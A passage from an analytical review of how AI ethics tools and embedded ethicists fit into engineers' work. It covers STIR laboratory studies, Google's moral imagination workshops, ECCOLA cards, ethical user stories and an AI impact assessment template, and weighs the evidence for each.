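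Seven raters who did not know which tool each participant had used judged the harms no more likely or severe on average. These ratings are weak evidence of quality, because the raters barely agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A longer list could therefore contain better ideas or just more of them.

There is some evidence that participants' thinking also changed. At first, most looked for technical failures, such as a wrong summary. After using any of the three tools, more began by considering who would use the system and for what. The shift was strongest with Farsight. One participant described moving away from a "very engineering" perspective. This suggests that a tool can fit into engineers' work and still prompt them to consider more than technical failures.

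However, the difference may have come from Farsight's content or ease of use rather than its place in the workflow. Farsight gave people examples tailored to their prompt, while the guide gave them general questions and definitions. Participants also found Farsight easier to use. The same generated examples in a separate document might have worked just as well. The evaluation also could not measure adoption, because the researchers told everyone to use a tool. People with deadlines may learn to ignore the alert symbol, as they do with security warnings.

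### An experiment that would isolate externality

None of these experiments changed how external a tool seemed to practitioners without changing something else:

| Experiment | What differed between groups | Why it does not isolate externality | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara and colleagues | Whether people saw a code | Both groups did not get the same content | Intentions |
| Cowgill and colleagues, engineers | Training data, reminder, technical paper | The paper added knowledge and reading time | Actual decisions in a set task, through the algorithms built |
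| Cowgill and colleagues, managers | The expert's field, notation and typesetting | Science was not the managers' own field | Attitudes and recommendations |
| Nahar and colleagues | Type of story | Both types were about the person's own project | Time, harms listed, signs of reflection |
| Wang and colleagues | Place in the workflow, content, ease of use | All three changed together | Harms listed, opinions of the tools |

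A better experiment would begin with a task that both groups can do in the same way. For example, a team that builds lending models could compare how often its model wrongly rejects good applicants in each age bracket. Both versions of the tool would include this comparison, with the same instructions and worked example, so neither group would know more or have more to do.

The two versions would differ only in presentation. The external version would come from the company's ethics office and describe the comparison as a fairness requirement, while the internal version would come from senior engineers and describe it as a test for a defect in the model. If ethicists and engineers wrote the instructions together, the company could truthfully name either group as the source. Both versions would open automatically at the same point before a release, and the team would decide what to do about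 the result.

Before the trial, people who won't take part in it should try both versions. The two versions should take the same time and lead to the same answers, but people should be more likely to say that the internal version is about their own work. If they aren't, a null result in the trial would mean only that the rewriting had failed.

The company would assign whole teams at random, since teammates placed in different groups would soon tell each other what they had seen. It should include every team, because volunteers would mostly be people who already support the tool. It could also give half the teams in each group two hours per release set aside for using the tool. This would show whether presentation matters more than time, and whether a familiar presentation helps only when people have time to use the tool.

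Adoption would be the share of teams that complete the comparison over, say, six months, long enough for any novelty to wear off. Assessors who do not know which version a team received would measure the effect by testing the released models for the defect. Asking people whether they liked the tool would add little.

The trial would have to be fairly large. If a share $p_1$ of teams completes the external version and $p_2$ the internal one, the number of teams needed for each version is roughly

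$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A rise from 20 to 40 percent would require about 80 teams per version, and a rise from 20 to 30 percent about 290. Finding out whether presentation and time reinforce each other would take about four times as many teams for an effect of the same size. Few companies have that many teams doing similar work, so several would probably have to take part.

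If the internal version raised adoption, later trials could change the tool's named maker, its language and its place in the workflow one at a time. Authority would need a separate trial, because letting an outside office stop a release changes a team's power as well as how external the tool seems.

Researchers could start more cheaply by hiring freelance engineers for a short modelling job, including one version of the comparison as an optional step, and inspecting the models they deliver. This could not reproduce the pressures inside a company, because freelancers have no colleagues or ethics office to argue with, but it would measure what engineers do when only the presentation changes.

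## Workshops and ethicists embedded in technical teams

An organisation can also bring ethics to a technical team by sending an ethicist to work alongside the engineers. Unlike a checklist, an ethicist can learn the engineers' vocabulary, ask about decisions while they are still open and answer objections. Social scientists tried this in biology and nanotechnology well before technology companies ran ethics workshops. They were partly reacting to an earlier programme that had kept ethics separate from the science.

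### From the genome project to synthetic biology

The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 and set out to read all of human DNA, paid for research on its own ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), including genetic privacy and discrimination. In *Mapping the Integrative Field*, Fisher, O'Rourke and colleagues (2015) describe this work as parallel research because it ran alongside the science without becoming part of how scientists worked.

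Critics complained that ELSI scholars could point out problems but had no part in the decisions that created them. According to *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026), Balmer and other social scientists who had worked with British synthetic biologists argued in 2016 that such ethics work often fails because it positions ethics as external commentary. Hladikova and colleagues made a very similar argument about AI nine years later. The critics' complaint is a little unfair to the ELSI programme, whose founders also wanted it to inform law and public policy, where an outside position matters less.

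A 2003 American law on nanotechnology called for "integrating research on societal, ethical, and environmental concerns" with the technical research, and European funders made similar demands. The law didn't specify how to do this, so researchers had to invent methods.

One early attempt was Human Practices, which Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett developed in and around two laboratories for synthetic biology, the field that redesigns living organisms. Anthropologists, ethicists and biologists were supposed to define problems together during the research and judge the collaboration by whether it helped everyone flourish. Rabinow and Bennett also believed in "frank speech", which a host laboratory may not always welcome. Fisher and colleagues list Rabinow among the scholars who later concluded that power imbalances can prevent meaningful collaboration.

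In *Left to their own devices*, Balmer and Bulpin (2013) describe spending ten months with six students from Sheffield who were entering an international competition to engineer micro-organisms. The students spent several hours a week building what Balmer and Bulpin called sociotechnical circuits and using them to reflect on how their project was developing. However, the competition already included social and ethical work, so the students had a reason to take part that most engineers lack.

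Scientists still treated social scientists as outsiders when the two worked together. In a 2015 paper that Lange and colleagues summarise, Balmer and others reported that their scientific collaborators cast them in set roles, such as representative of the public, foreteller of consequences, or critic. They wanted to be joint producers of the research but found this difficult. They later advised experimenting and reflecting together, taking risks, behaving like good neighbours, and talking openly about goals that the two sides do not share.

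### Socio-Technical Integration Research

Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR) gives this sort of collaboration a fixed procedure. Erik Fisher, the first author of the 2015 survey, developed it during a three-year laboratory study, and a coordinated set of twenty further studies followed. A humanist or social scientist joins a laboratory, usually for about 12 weeks, and works through these steps:

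1. The embedded scholar interviews each participant about the purpose of the research, who makes the decisions, and what social or ethical aspects it has.
2. The scholar then visits the laboratory and meets each participant regularly, often once a week.
3. At each meeting they take a decision that the participant is facing and map it under four headings: the opportunity (what there is to decide), the considerations that bear on it, the alternatives, and the likely outcomes.
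4. The scholar shows the participant the resulting account, and the participant corrects it.
5. At the end, the scholar repeats the first interview and compares the answers.

According to midstream modulation, the theory behind STIR, participants change in three stages. At first, social considerations influence their decisions without their noticing. They then become aware of this influence, and finally they may start to weigh these considerations deliberately. "Midstream" refers to the period between when research is funded and when its results are used, during which researchers make most of the technical choices.

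*What happens in the Lab* (Schuurbiers, 2011) describes a doctoral student at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands who had to choose whether to put a human gene or a mouse gene into a micro-organism. The student had discussed the choice with supervisors in purely technical terms, but told Schuurbiers that the mouse gene seemed "a bit … safer". Schuurbiers asked why the source mattered if a gene is only a sequence that a laboratory can synthesize. The student mentioned the public image of the work, and then a moral discomfort: "You put a piece of human in a micro-organism."

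The student had already decided on the mouse gene, so the conversation did not change the experiment. It brought out a moral consideration that was influencing the choice but that nobody had discussed. The student later said that ethics "can be very boring, until you reach dangerous territory".

STIR discussions start from a decision the researcher already cares about, so nobody has to persuade them that ethics is relevant in general. The scholar may be an outsider by profession, but asks about the researcher's own experiment.

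Practitioners of STIR disagree about how much the scholar should contribute. In *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026) want the scholar to ask questions without introducing any values or suggestions. Schuurbiers thought researchers have a duty to reflect on their work, and therefore openly brought in ethical topics. I expect the neutral version to cause less friction, but it could miss problems that no participant thinks of.

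### What changed in the laboratories

Schuurbiers worked with four doctoral students, two at Delft and two at Arizona State University, and spent 8 to 12 hours a week in their laboratories. A comparison group of four other students did only the first and last interviews.

The best-documented change in practice concerned lab coats. Schuurbiers had noticed researchers wearing gloves against acrylamide, a toxic chemical, then opening cupboards with the outer glove still on. A presentation about this to the whole research group started a heated debate, in which some argued for following the safety rules on lab coats, which hardly anyone wore. A few days later Schuurbiers heard that several members had started wearing them again. One had long kept a coat "clean and ironed on my chair" and put it on after seeing a colleague wear one.

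Schuurbiers points out that the visits got people to wear lab coats when the regulations had not. But this was compliance with an existing rule that mainly protects the wearer. The change also followed a talk to the group, so it is weak evidence for the one-to-one questioning that makes STIR distinctive. The deeper discussions, about genetic engineering or whether research should have to be socially useful, made students think in new ways but did not lead to directly observable changes in practice. Schuurbiers does not compare these students with the four who had only the interviews.

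The students became interested in the wider questions partly because the conversations helped their own work. One found a calculation error while preparing to explain an experiment, and another realised how many lines of research they had taken on. Schuurbiers concludes that this practical benefit seems to be a precondition for the more critical kind of reflection. This need also makes the scholar dependent on the hosts' goodwill, and Schuurbiers admits that a guest cannot let criticism disrupt the relationship.

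In *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry*, Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012) applied the method at DSM, a large Dutch science company. Flipse held ten weekly conversations with each of five researchers who were designing a greener way to make a product normally derived from petrochemicals. Flipse and colleagues added economic considerations to the protocol because researchers in a company seldom make decisions on technical and social grounds alone.

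Before the conversations began, Flipse and colleagues asked the five researchers whether they regarded the conversations as part of their work or as something extra. Four said extra, at least in terms of time. Afterwards, all five described the conversations as part of their work, although one said only that they "could be" and doubted that this would suit everybody. The meetings still took about an hour a week, so a reduction in time does not explain the change.

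An ethics activity can therefore stop seeming external to the people who take part in it. But this may be a result of adopting the activity rather than the reason they adopted it, which is why Rogers recommended asking about compatibility early. The participating researchers also gave their answers to Flipse, whom they had met every week and evidently liked, so they may have answered more favorably.

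Not all the changes at DSM were clearly about ethics. The lead geneticist wanted to speak at a conference, but the business department had refused permission to reveal the technology. During the conversations, the geneticist moved from scientific arguments to commercial ones about the product's sustainability, and eventually got permission. Flipse and colleagues count this as a deliberate use of social considerations. But Flipse had also discussed the request with the executives, so we can't tell whose argument worked. Learning to persuade management is also useful for many things besides ethics.

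The most recent study suggests that the method still changes attitudes more readily than actions. Yaddanapudi and colleagues followed four early-career researchers on a German COVID-19 project for 12 weeks, after a fifth dropped out for lack of time. One researcher at first thought talking to the public took time away from laboratory work, but by the end found the public's reactions encouraging. The study presents this as a full progression to deliberate change, but in the last step the researcher only says they would "absolutely join" the institute's open science day. Two other researchers did act. One looked for ways to make a product cheaper, and the other redistributed project money within a research group.

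All three studies are tiny, and in each the embedded scholar helped judge the results. They make it plausible that regular questioning can make researchers more aware of the social side of their work, but they provide much less evidence that it changes the research itself.

### Four modes of integration

STIR is only one way to bring an outsider into technical work. Fisher and colleagues sort such methods by asking two questions. One is whether the method serves goals the experts already have, which they call native values, or introduces alternative values. The other is whether it strengthens abilities the experts already have, their native capacities, or brings in alternative capacities such as outside knowledge and methods. Crossing the two gives four modes:

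| | Native capacities | Alternative capacities |
|---|---|---|
| **Alternative values** | Problematise: STIR. Experts may resist it. | Reform: Human Practices. Experts may eject the outsiders. |
| **Native values** | Facilitate: the Toolbox Project. Experts may co-opt it. | Augment: Value Sensitive Design. Experts may leave ethics to the specialists. |

Human Practices is a reform effort because it brings an unfamiliar ideal and its own concepts into the laboratory. STIR is also meant to get researchers to question their goals, but it relies on their own ability to reflect.

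The Toolbox Project facilitates workshops for interdisciplinary research teams. Team members respond to statements about what counts as good research and then discuss their differences. The workshops are meant to improve communication within the team, whatever the team is trying to achieve.

Value Sensitive Design gives designers new methods, usually to support a project that is already under way. Its practitioners identify the people a technology affects and the values at stake, study how those values work in practice, and examine how the technology supports or obstructs them.

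Fisher and colleagues expect reform to be the hardest mode and facilitation the easiest, because reform requires experts to learn more, and perhaps to unlearn some of what they took for granted, without connecting this to what they already wanted. On this account, experts will resist a method less if it fits their existing goals, but it will also lead them to question less. Fisher and colleagues add that the boundaries between modes are loose and that a good practitioner may need to move between them. The four examples do not test the prediction about difficulty, and two of the authors helped to create methods on the list, Fisher with STIR and O'Rourke with the Toolbox.

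### Moral imagination workshops at Google

A company can hardly put an ethicist beside every engineer for 12 weeks. Lange and colleagues used a shorter format at Google, where they held more than 70 workshops on "moral imagination" for product and research teams between 2019 and 2025, with about 1,000 participants in total. By moral imagination they mean the ability to recognise that one's view of a decision is limited and to imagine other views that reveal new options or considerations. In Fisher and colleagues' terms, the workshops mostly problematise, but they also augment when facilitators introduce unfamiliar ethical concepts.

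The workshops were meant to make engineers feel that their job includes responsibility for the social effects of their work as well as its technical quality. Teams could also ask whether they were solving the right problem and whether to drop a goal.

Participation was voluntary. A team lead, product manager or other member usually asked for a workshop, and the facilitators met that person beforehand to learn about the project and agree on the aims. The workshop itself took one or two days and had three phases:

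1. **Reflect.** The facilitators present a technomoral scenario, a story about the team's own technology at some point in the future, when its ethical implications have become obvious. Participants play the parts of users, regulators, affected communities or people who want to misuse the technology.
2. **Articulate.** The team discusses which values are at stake, whose interests the technology affects, what the team is responsible for and what it does not know. Facilitators offer concepts such as fairness and autonomy when participants have trouble expressing a concern.
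3. **Action.** The team writes Responsibility Objectives, which are specific commitments to investigate something, change a design or review a decision. These go into the planning documents it already uses.

The workshops averaged roughly 14 people, within the 8 to 16 that Lange and colleagues recommend. Groups of more than 20 tended to make shallower commitments. A typical 14-person workshop used 14 to 28 days of staff time, plus preparation, which is far more than a checklist takes.

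Lange and colleagues later analysed the programme's records, including scenarios, worksheets and facilitators' notes, along with observations from 10 workshops and interviews with facilitators and some participants. They studied the best-documented workshops closely, looking for moments when a discussion took off or broke down, and then checked whether the same patterns appeared in the other workshops.

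### Epistemic trust and its failure modes

Lange and colleagues attribute the difference between good and bad sessions to epistemic trust, the degree to which participants find a workshop and its facilitators credible and worth their effort. In their model, a workshop's design affects how much participants trust it. Trust makes them willing to take part, voice concerns and reconsider their views, which leads to better ethical reasoning and follow-up.

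They divide epistemic trust into five dimensions and list 24 failure modes, 20 within the dimensions and four that arise between them. Nine design principles are supposed to prevent the failures. The table gives one failure and one response for each dimension:

| Dimension | What trust requires | One failure mode | Design principle and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Participants connect the ethics to their own work | The scenario does not resemble the team's project | Contextual tailoring: rebuild the scenario around the team's concerns |
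| Inclusivity | Everyone can speak and disagree | Senior people dominate and juniors go quiet | Structured voice distribution: collect written answers before anyone speaks |
| Agency | Participants feel that the ethical questions are theirs | "That's a policy decision" | Deliberative ownership: return to what the team can influence |
| Authority | Facilitators and content seem credible | A facilitator gets the technology wrong | Dual-expertise facilitation: use people who know both ethics and the technology |
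| Alignment | Ethics supports the team's work and carries over into it | Good ideas disappear after the workshop | Artefact integration: write commitments into project documents |

The other four principles are to avoid presenting ethics as a correction, challenge people without attacking them, be open about goals, and explain why adults are doing role-play. Some senior engineers thought the role-play was silly, but one willing person was often enough to get the others to join in.

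Epistemic trust covers more than whether a workshop seems external. Relevance is mostly about language and content, while Alignment includes the workshop's place in the workflow. Authority means the facilitators' credibility, so it is closer to who made a tool than to whose power backs it. Inclusivity matches none of the four senses of "external", since a team of engineers could design and run its own ethics session in which the manager talks and everyone else agrees. Lange and colleagues found that teams that worked well together sometimes had shallower ethical discussions because disagreeing was socially risky.

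Avoiding one failure can lead a facilitator into another. Calling on quiet participants can include them, but in several sessions it produced only short, reluctant answers. A facilitator who is fluent in engineering terms earns credibility but may then accept the engineers' view of the problem without question. One facilitator described the solution as "earning the right to push back". If this is right, a facilitator needs to seem enough of an insider that engineers will listen, while keeping an outside perspective to contribute.

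However, the model has a circularity problem. Lange and colleagues list observable signs of each dimension, and the signs of Alignment include participants taking follow-up action, which is also one of the outcomes that trust is supposed to produce. An observer who sees a team act on its commitments would therefore count the same event as evidence of both trust and its effect. A fair test would need to measure trust separately, for example with a questionnaire before the team has had a chance to act.

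### Two episodes from the workshops

In a workshop for a core computing infrastructure team, one engineer said that "ethics is subjective" and asked whether the facilitators had come to impose outside constraints on the design process. Other participants doubted that academic ethics was relevant to their work. The facilitators later gathered that earlier corporate training had seemed abstract and remote from engineering. During the session, they stopped to explain that the workshop was not there to punish anyone and that the scenario was a way for the team to examine its own design choices. People who had been guarded then joined in more readily.

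The engineer had raised two objections, one about whether ethics has right answers and one about who was in charge. The facilitators addressed only the second, but engagement still improved. Perhaps participants cared more about control, as Abbott's theory of jurisdiction would suggest, or they may just have relaxed as the day went on.

The facilitators' reassurance was believable because the programme was voluntary and separate from any compliance review. Engineers would have good reason to doubt the same reassurance from an ethics office that can stop a release. The episode therefore supports careful framing only when the framing is true.

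In the other episode, the lead facilitator misdescribed the architecture of a complex networked system to the experienced team that managed it. Team members exchanged glances, and several visibly withdrew. A second facilitator, who knew the field better, acknowledged the mistake and explained how the ethical point still applied once the description was corrected. The team re-engaged and identified ethical risks in the system's dependencies.

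Both facilitators worked for the same company as the team, but that was not enough to make them insiders. The team seemed to care about whether they understood the system. The ethical point still held after the correction, but the team had been ready to dismiss it because of an error about something else. People who don't have time to check an argument often judge it by the speaker's competence. That is reasonable enough, but it means they can dismiss a sound ethical concern because the person raising it had no technical colleague to help. Lange and colleagues add that in other workshops, facilitators who lost credibility in a similar way could not always regain it that day.

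### Tailored scenarios and written commitments

In the interviews, tailoring the scenario stood out as the most valuable thing facilitators could do. Lange and colleagues suggest that participants could connect ethical principles to design decisions when the story was about their own product. They couldn't make that connection in early workshops, which discussed fairness or autonomy as general principles. Those who had been through corporate ethics training, or in one case a college philosophy course, often doubted that philosophy had anything to offer their work. Tailoring the scenario also gave facilitators a reason to learn about the project beforehand, which made technical mistakes less likely.

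But a scenario that describes only what the team already knows reveals nothing, and if it is set too far in the future, participants no longer recognise their technology, so facilitators had to find a point in between. This fits the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, in which a story's relevance to the practitioner's project was not enough to hold attention.

Teams that wrote a Responsibility Objective into their project documents showed signs of continued attention in later discussions, while workshops that ended in general conversation typically had little visible effect afterward. Google teams plan their work with OKRs (objectives and key results) and product requirements documents, which they consult again as a project proceeds, so a Responsibility Objective in one of these documents comes up at the next planning meeting even if nobody remembers the workshop. The Ethics Owner in the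 European city turned workshop ideas into tasks on the team's to-do list for the same reason.

This comparison may overstate the effect of writing commitments down. Teams that cared more about ethics were probably more willing to write them down, and might have followed up anyway. The method also favours written commitments, because a researcher who searches project records for traces of a workshop will most easily find those the team deliberately recorded. The researcher would miss an engineer who quietly made a better decision three months later.

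One of Lange and colleagues' own cases also suggests that documents are not always the best place for a commitment. Shortly after the team's workshop, a corporate reorganisation changed the scope of its project, and the team eventually shelved its objectives. The presentation and internal website the team had made about the ethical issues lasted longer than the objectives, and the presentation attracted interest from neighbouring teams.

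Tailoring and written commitments did not solve the problem of time. Teams near a major launch treated ethical questions that did not affect their current work as a luxury, and tended to postpone taking part when it mattered most. These teams had asked for a workshop, so their reluctance probably did not come from a belief that ethics was irrelevant to them.

### Limits of the Google evidence

Voluntary participation is the most serious limitation for the externality argument, as it is for most interviews with practitioners. Lange and colleagues have no data on teams that declined. Some sceptics attended because managers sometimes signed up whole teams, but they came with colleagues who wanted to be there.

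All the workshops took place at one large company with its own engineering culture. A start-up, hospital or public agency might have different failures and might not be able to afford facilitators who are expert in both ethics and machine learning.

The authors also designed and ran the programme, and all seven worked at Google at some point during the research. They looked for cases that did not fit their categories and discussed alternative explanations, which helps, but they did so with the same team of facilitators. In most of the episodes they report, a facilitator notices a problem, responds skilfully and wins back the participants, and facilitators are likely to remember such moments well.

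The main limitation is that Lange and colleagues did not measure outcomes. They had no comparison group and did not systematically check whether teams kept their commitments. They also do not say how many workshops had each failure, so we can't tell which failures are common. They acknowledge all this and call their failure modes and principles practitioner hypotheses.

Even so, they conclude that epistemic trust within a team is necessary for responsible innovation, though not sufficient. Their evidence cannot show that trust is necessary, because it includes no teams that had to change their practice without trusting anyone. Some teams might do so, since companies report following data protection law whether or not their engineers find the lawyers credible. The narrower claim that trust is necessary for an honest discussion of problems that no rule covers seems more plausible.

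## How a tool is built into practitioners' own work

Few organisations can give every technical team an ethicist or a two-day workshop, so most will depend on tools that practitioners can use by themselves. Designers have tried several ways to make such tools part of ordinary technical work. Hladikova and colleagues put ethical guidance on the kind of website that software teams use for manuals, a Finnish group turned it into cards for planning meetings, and researchers mainly at Nokia Bell Labs rewrote the AI impact assessment with the people who would have to complete it. Most of the evidence on these designs is about what people thought of a tool or wrote with it, and very little is about what they built.

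### A website for autonomous driving companies

Hladikova and colleagues started from the Morley typology, dropped the methods and tools that were no longer available, and added newer material such as the AI Risk Management Framework. They noted each entry's practical aim and the ethical theory behind it. At the training stage, for example, the aim of protecting personal data leads to programs that remove that data or replace it with synthetic data.

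The resulting tool has eight pages. Seven follow the stages of a project (development, design, training, building, testing, deployment and monitoring), and the eighth is about fostering ethics and virtues. It also has a tab for the autonomous vehicle industry and a search function that answers questions in ordinary language.

The pages are on GitBook, a platform for technical documentation. GitBook synchronises with Git, the system programmers use to record and share changes to their code. The tool's MIT licence lets anyone copy and change it, so a company can make its own version and edit the ethics pages much as it edits its software.

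This makes the tool less external in some ways, because the format is familiar and a team that rewrites the pages has helped make the tool. But engineers usually open documentation when they have a question. Someone who sees no ethical problem in a project, like many of the data scientists whom Nahar and colleagues met, has no reason to visit the site.

The tool also inherits the typology's uneven coverage. The published inventory has 28 rows, nine of them for explainability. Autonomy has one row, which is marked "N/A" and lists no tool.

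### Nine responses

In January 2024 Hladikova and colleagues emailed a survey to 40 autonomous driving companies. They received nine responses, seven of them complete. Five respondents worked in software development, three in research and development, and one in product management.

All nine called the tool relatable, and seven approved of its flow. Three answered yes on adoption, three answered no, and the published results don't include an answer for the other three.

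These numbers are weak evidence. Even in a random sample, nine out of nine would be compatible with a true figure as low as 66 percent, and three out of six with anything from 12 to 88 percent. The sample wasn't random, because people who find ethics irrelevant are probably the least likely to answer an email about it. The survey also had no comparison group with a general version of the tool, so it can't show that the material on autonomous vehicles made any difference. People who say in a survey that they would adopt a tool may not go on to use it at work.

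Four of the nine practitioners somewhat agreed that AI ethics researchers "live in an ivory tower", and none disagreed. Yet all nine found a tool made by such researchers relatable. Practitioners can apparently see a tool's makers as outsiders and still recognise their own work in the tool.

The respondents also said the tool lacked worked examples, case studies and step-by-step instructions. They wanted to know which steps were critical and which a small team could skip. The tool also left some technical questions unanswered, such as how to define an ethical metric or handle edge cases.

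Respondents often said that the language was still too high-level, though all of them had called the tool relatable. Hladikova and colleagues take this complaint as further evidence that ethics tools need to be relatable and contextualised, but a lack of knowledge would explain it at least as well. An engineer may see that fairness matters to a pedestrian detector without knowing what to measure.

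Hladikova and colleagues warn that their tool could encourage superficial compliance, especially in organisations with few resources. This risk seems real because a short-staffed team that asks for itemised lists may mainly want something it can finish.

### Cards for agile teams

Researchers at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland designed a method called ECCOLA for agile teams, which plan their work in short rounds called sprints and revise the plan after each one. The method is a deck of 21 cards in eight themes, such as transparency, data and fairness (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2020, *ECCOLA*). Each card has a reason to care about an issue, questions to consider, a practical example and space for notes. One question on the communication card is whether users know they are dealing with an AI system and not a person.

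Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2021), in *ECCOLA*, a longer account of the same method, set out how a team should use the deck in each sprint:

1. The team chooses the cards that are relevant to the coming work and briefly records why it left out the others.
2. During the sprint, members keep the chosen cards at hand and write on them what they discussed and did.
3. At the end, the team checks that it took the actions it had planned, and revises its selection.

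The notes leave a record of choices and trade-offs that somebody can examine later.

The designers developed this format by watching people misuse earlier ones. In 2018 they had five student teams use RESOLVEDD, a ready-made procedure from business ethics. It got the teams talking about ethics, but the students found it poorly suited to their work and quickly lost commitment when nobody required them to use it. Rogers similarly warned about people who adopt something partly for a payment.

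The group then wrote its own cards and tried three versions in 2019 with 27 student teams working on autonomous shipping. The first version had academic references, which no team reported using. The early cards also used a special notation for describing software methods, so people had to learn it as well as the cards. Students were supposed to use the deck by following a fixed process, which they felt added another process to their existing work. They ignored the instructions and picked out individual cards, and the designers eventually made that the official method.

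This is a good example of learning from how people work, because the designers probably learned more from the students' disobedience than they would have from asking about usability. But a team that chooses its own cards can leave out the awkward ones, and having to record a reason is only a mild deterrent.

In the first trial on a real project, two members of a blockchain team used an adapted deck alongside Scrum, a common agile method. They used about six cards per sprint and liked the combination. The group later worked with two companies. *A Deployment Model to Extend Ethically Aligned AI Implementation Method ECCOLA* (2021) reports an early validation in which the cards made developers and product managers pay more attention to ethics even when nobody enforced their use. If so, ECCOLA did better than RESOLVEDD. But *Governance of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems* (2021) noted that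 nobody had yet analysed the method beyond its own development and validation.

Vakkuri and colleagues acknowledge that no benchmark exists for when a system is ethical enough, so they aimed to raise awareness. Awareness is useful, but a team can discuss a card well without being obliged to change the product.

### From cards to requirements

Agile teams already write user stories, short descriptions of what somebody wants from a system and why, and keep them in a backlog, a shared list of future tasks. In *Making ethics practical*, Halme, Jantunen and colleagues (2024) propose ethical user stories, which have the same form plus a reference to the ethical framework behind them.

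One example comes from a real project to manage the flow of passengers through harbours. In the user story, a passenger wants the system not to store personal data unnecessarily, so that nobody can misuse or steal it. The acceptance criteria, which define when the work is finished, require the system to follow European data protection law and to anonymise or destroy identifying data within the legal time limit. They also require the company to communicate its privacy policy. The ethical reference is ECCOLA's card on privacy and data.

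A developer can take this story from the backlog like any other. But its criteria mostly restate the law, and a deadline for deleting data is unusually easy to check. A story about dignity would be much harder to finish, so a team that relies on user stories could address only the principles that are easy to turn into tasks.

Halme and colleagues studied 689 user stories by students and people in industry. In one course, nine student teams wrote stories with ECCOLA cards and six wrote them without an ethical framework. The researchers scored these stories on ordinary measures of quality, such as whether a story was small and testable. In a later exercise with 137 stories, three evaluators judged which ones had any ethical content, and two more repeated the work to understand why people disagreed. The disagreement shows that whether a requirement counts as "ethical" is a matter of judgement.

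Halme and colleagues analysed what people wrote, and they say that user stories alone cannot establish whether the finished system is ethical. They also say that the process has to begin with some motivation to build an ethical system, which the customer supplied in the harbour project. A team whose customer doesn't care about ethics would have much less reason to use the same template.

RE4AI, a web guide that builds on ECCOLA, has 26 cards that connect ethical principles to prompts for user stories. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* (2025) reports that forty computing students found it practical, and adds that methods of this kind depend heavily on the continuing involvement of a varied group of stakeholders. Involving these people costs more than providing the cards.

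### An impact assessment designed with its users

An AI impact assessment is a report on whom a system could affect, how it might harm or benefit them, and what the organisation will do about the risks. The European Union's AI Act requires one for some high-risk uses, so the authority comes from outside the field, and the people designing the report can't change that. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) instead worked with practitioners to change the report's form, in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*.

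The researchers first worked with two compliance experts to sort the relevant parts of the AI Act, the AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, into topics. They then held 30-minute sessions with 14 practitioners and six more compliance experts, revising the report template after each batch until they reached a fifth version. The template has sections on the system's use and the teams behind it, risks, mitigation, benefits, and governance. Practitioners respond to 32 simple statements that correspond to parts of the report, so they do not start from a blank page.

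The most instructive change was to the section on risks. The regulations and standards refer to effects on individuals, groups, organisations and societies, and practitioners had trouble imagining realistic risks under those headings. The template therefore groups risks by whether they arise from the system's technical capability, from people's interaction with it, or from its wider effects on society and the environment. This contextualisation is useful because practitioners can start with the component they know and work outwards, while the form still covers harm to society.

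Bogucka and colleagues tested the template by using it to write a report on an AI companion for meetings. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts compared this report with a generic one about the same system. They rated the new report as more complete and broader, and rated both as easy to navigate and suitable for different roles. One practitioner said the new report convinced them that the meeting companion was high risk.

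There are reasons to be careful with these results:

- The participants read a finished report. Two other practitioners had supplied the answers and the researchers had put them into the form, so the evaluation says little about how hard it is to complete.
- The paper describes the eight practitioners as new to the project, but its tables give them almost exactly the same ages, specialities and years of experience as eight people who had helped to design the template. This could be an error in a table. If they were the same people, their approval counts for less.
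- Everyone received summaries of the regulations beforehand, which most teams would not read for pleasure.

Participants also wanted the template to fit their existing work. One compliance expert said it "should not be an additional burdensome process", and six people asked for automated help filling it in. A language model could draft a list of risks, but Bogucka and colleagues also think that people learn by working through the assessment. A team that saves time by accepting a generated draft unread would miss that learning.

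*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) later condensed such reports into a short card with icons and plain language. In an online study, 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public used either the card or a full report to write an email for or against a proposed AI system. People with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. This is stronger evidence than ratings because participants had to use the information. However, the experiment only tested how well the card communicates an assessment, and participants did not build or change a system.

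### Ethics prompts and ethics review

In the simplest proposal, Morley and colleagues suggest putting ethics prompts into project software and making ethics review as routine as code review. A program such as Jira, which teams use to plan and track tasks, could show a particular question at a particular stage of a project.

The proposal has two additions that would make the prompts more useful. Teams could broaden their user research to cover how the product affects people as well as what users need. Practitioners also need to know "what good looks like", which detailed case studies could show them until standards exist. Morley and colleagues want the practitioners responsible for a good design, and the people it affects, to help write these cases. The respondents in the autonomous driving survey asked for much the same thing about two years later.

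Morley and colleagues did not build or test the prompts. The closest experiment is the evaluation of Farsight. Farsight improved people's lists of possible harms, but the evaluation could not measure adoption.

The comparison with code review mainly shows what a prompt lacks. In many teams, a programmer can't add a change to the product until another programmer has approved it. The reviewer has a specific piece of code to read and a fairly good idea of what would count as a fault. With a pop-up question about fairness, a busy engineer can close it, nobody has to read the answer, and there may be no agreement on what a bad answer would be. To make ethics review work like code review, a company would need to give somebody the right to send work back and a standard for deciding when to do so.

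### Six design steps

ECCOLA, the impact assessment template and the proposed prompts mostly change a tool's language and its place in the workflow. They do much less about who can act on the results. A designer who wants to influence decisions as well as discussions could proceed as follows:

1. Study the work. Follow a team through a whole release and note which documents it opens, which instructions it ignores and what delays it. Interviews alone tend to miss people who see nothing ethical in their work.
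2. Find the decision points. These are moments when an ethical consideration could still change something, such as choosing the training data, setting a threshold or approving a release. Note who makes each decision.
3. Translate one principle into a requirement, a measure and a test. The requirement describes what should be true of the system, the measure is something the team can observe, and the test is a rule for acting on it. The team should fix the rule before it sees the result.
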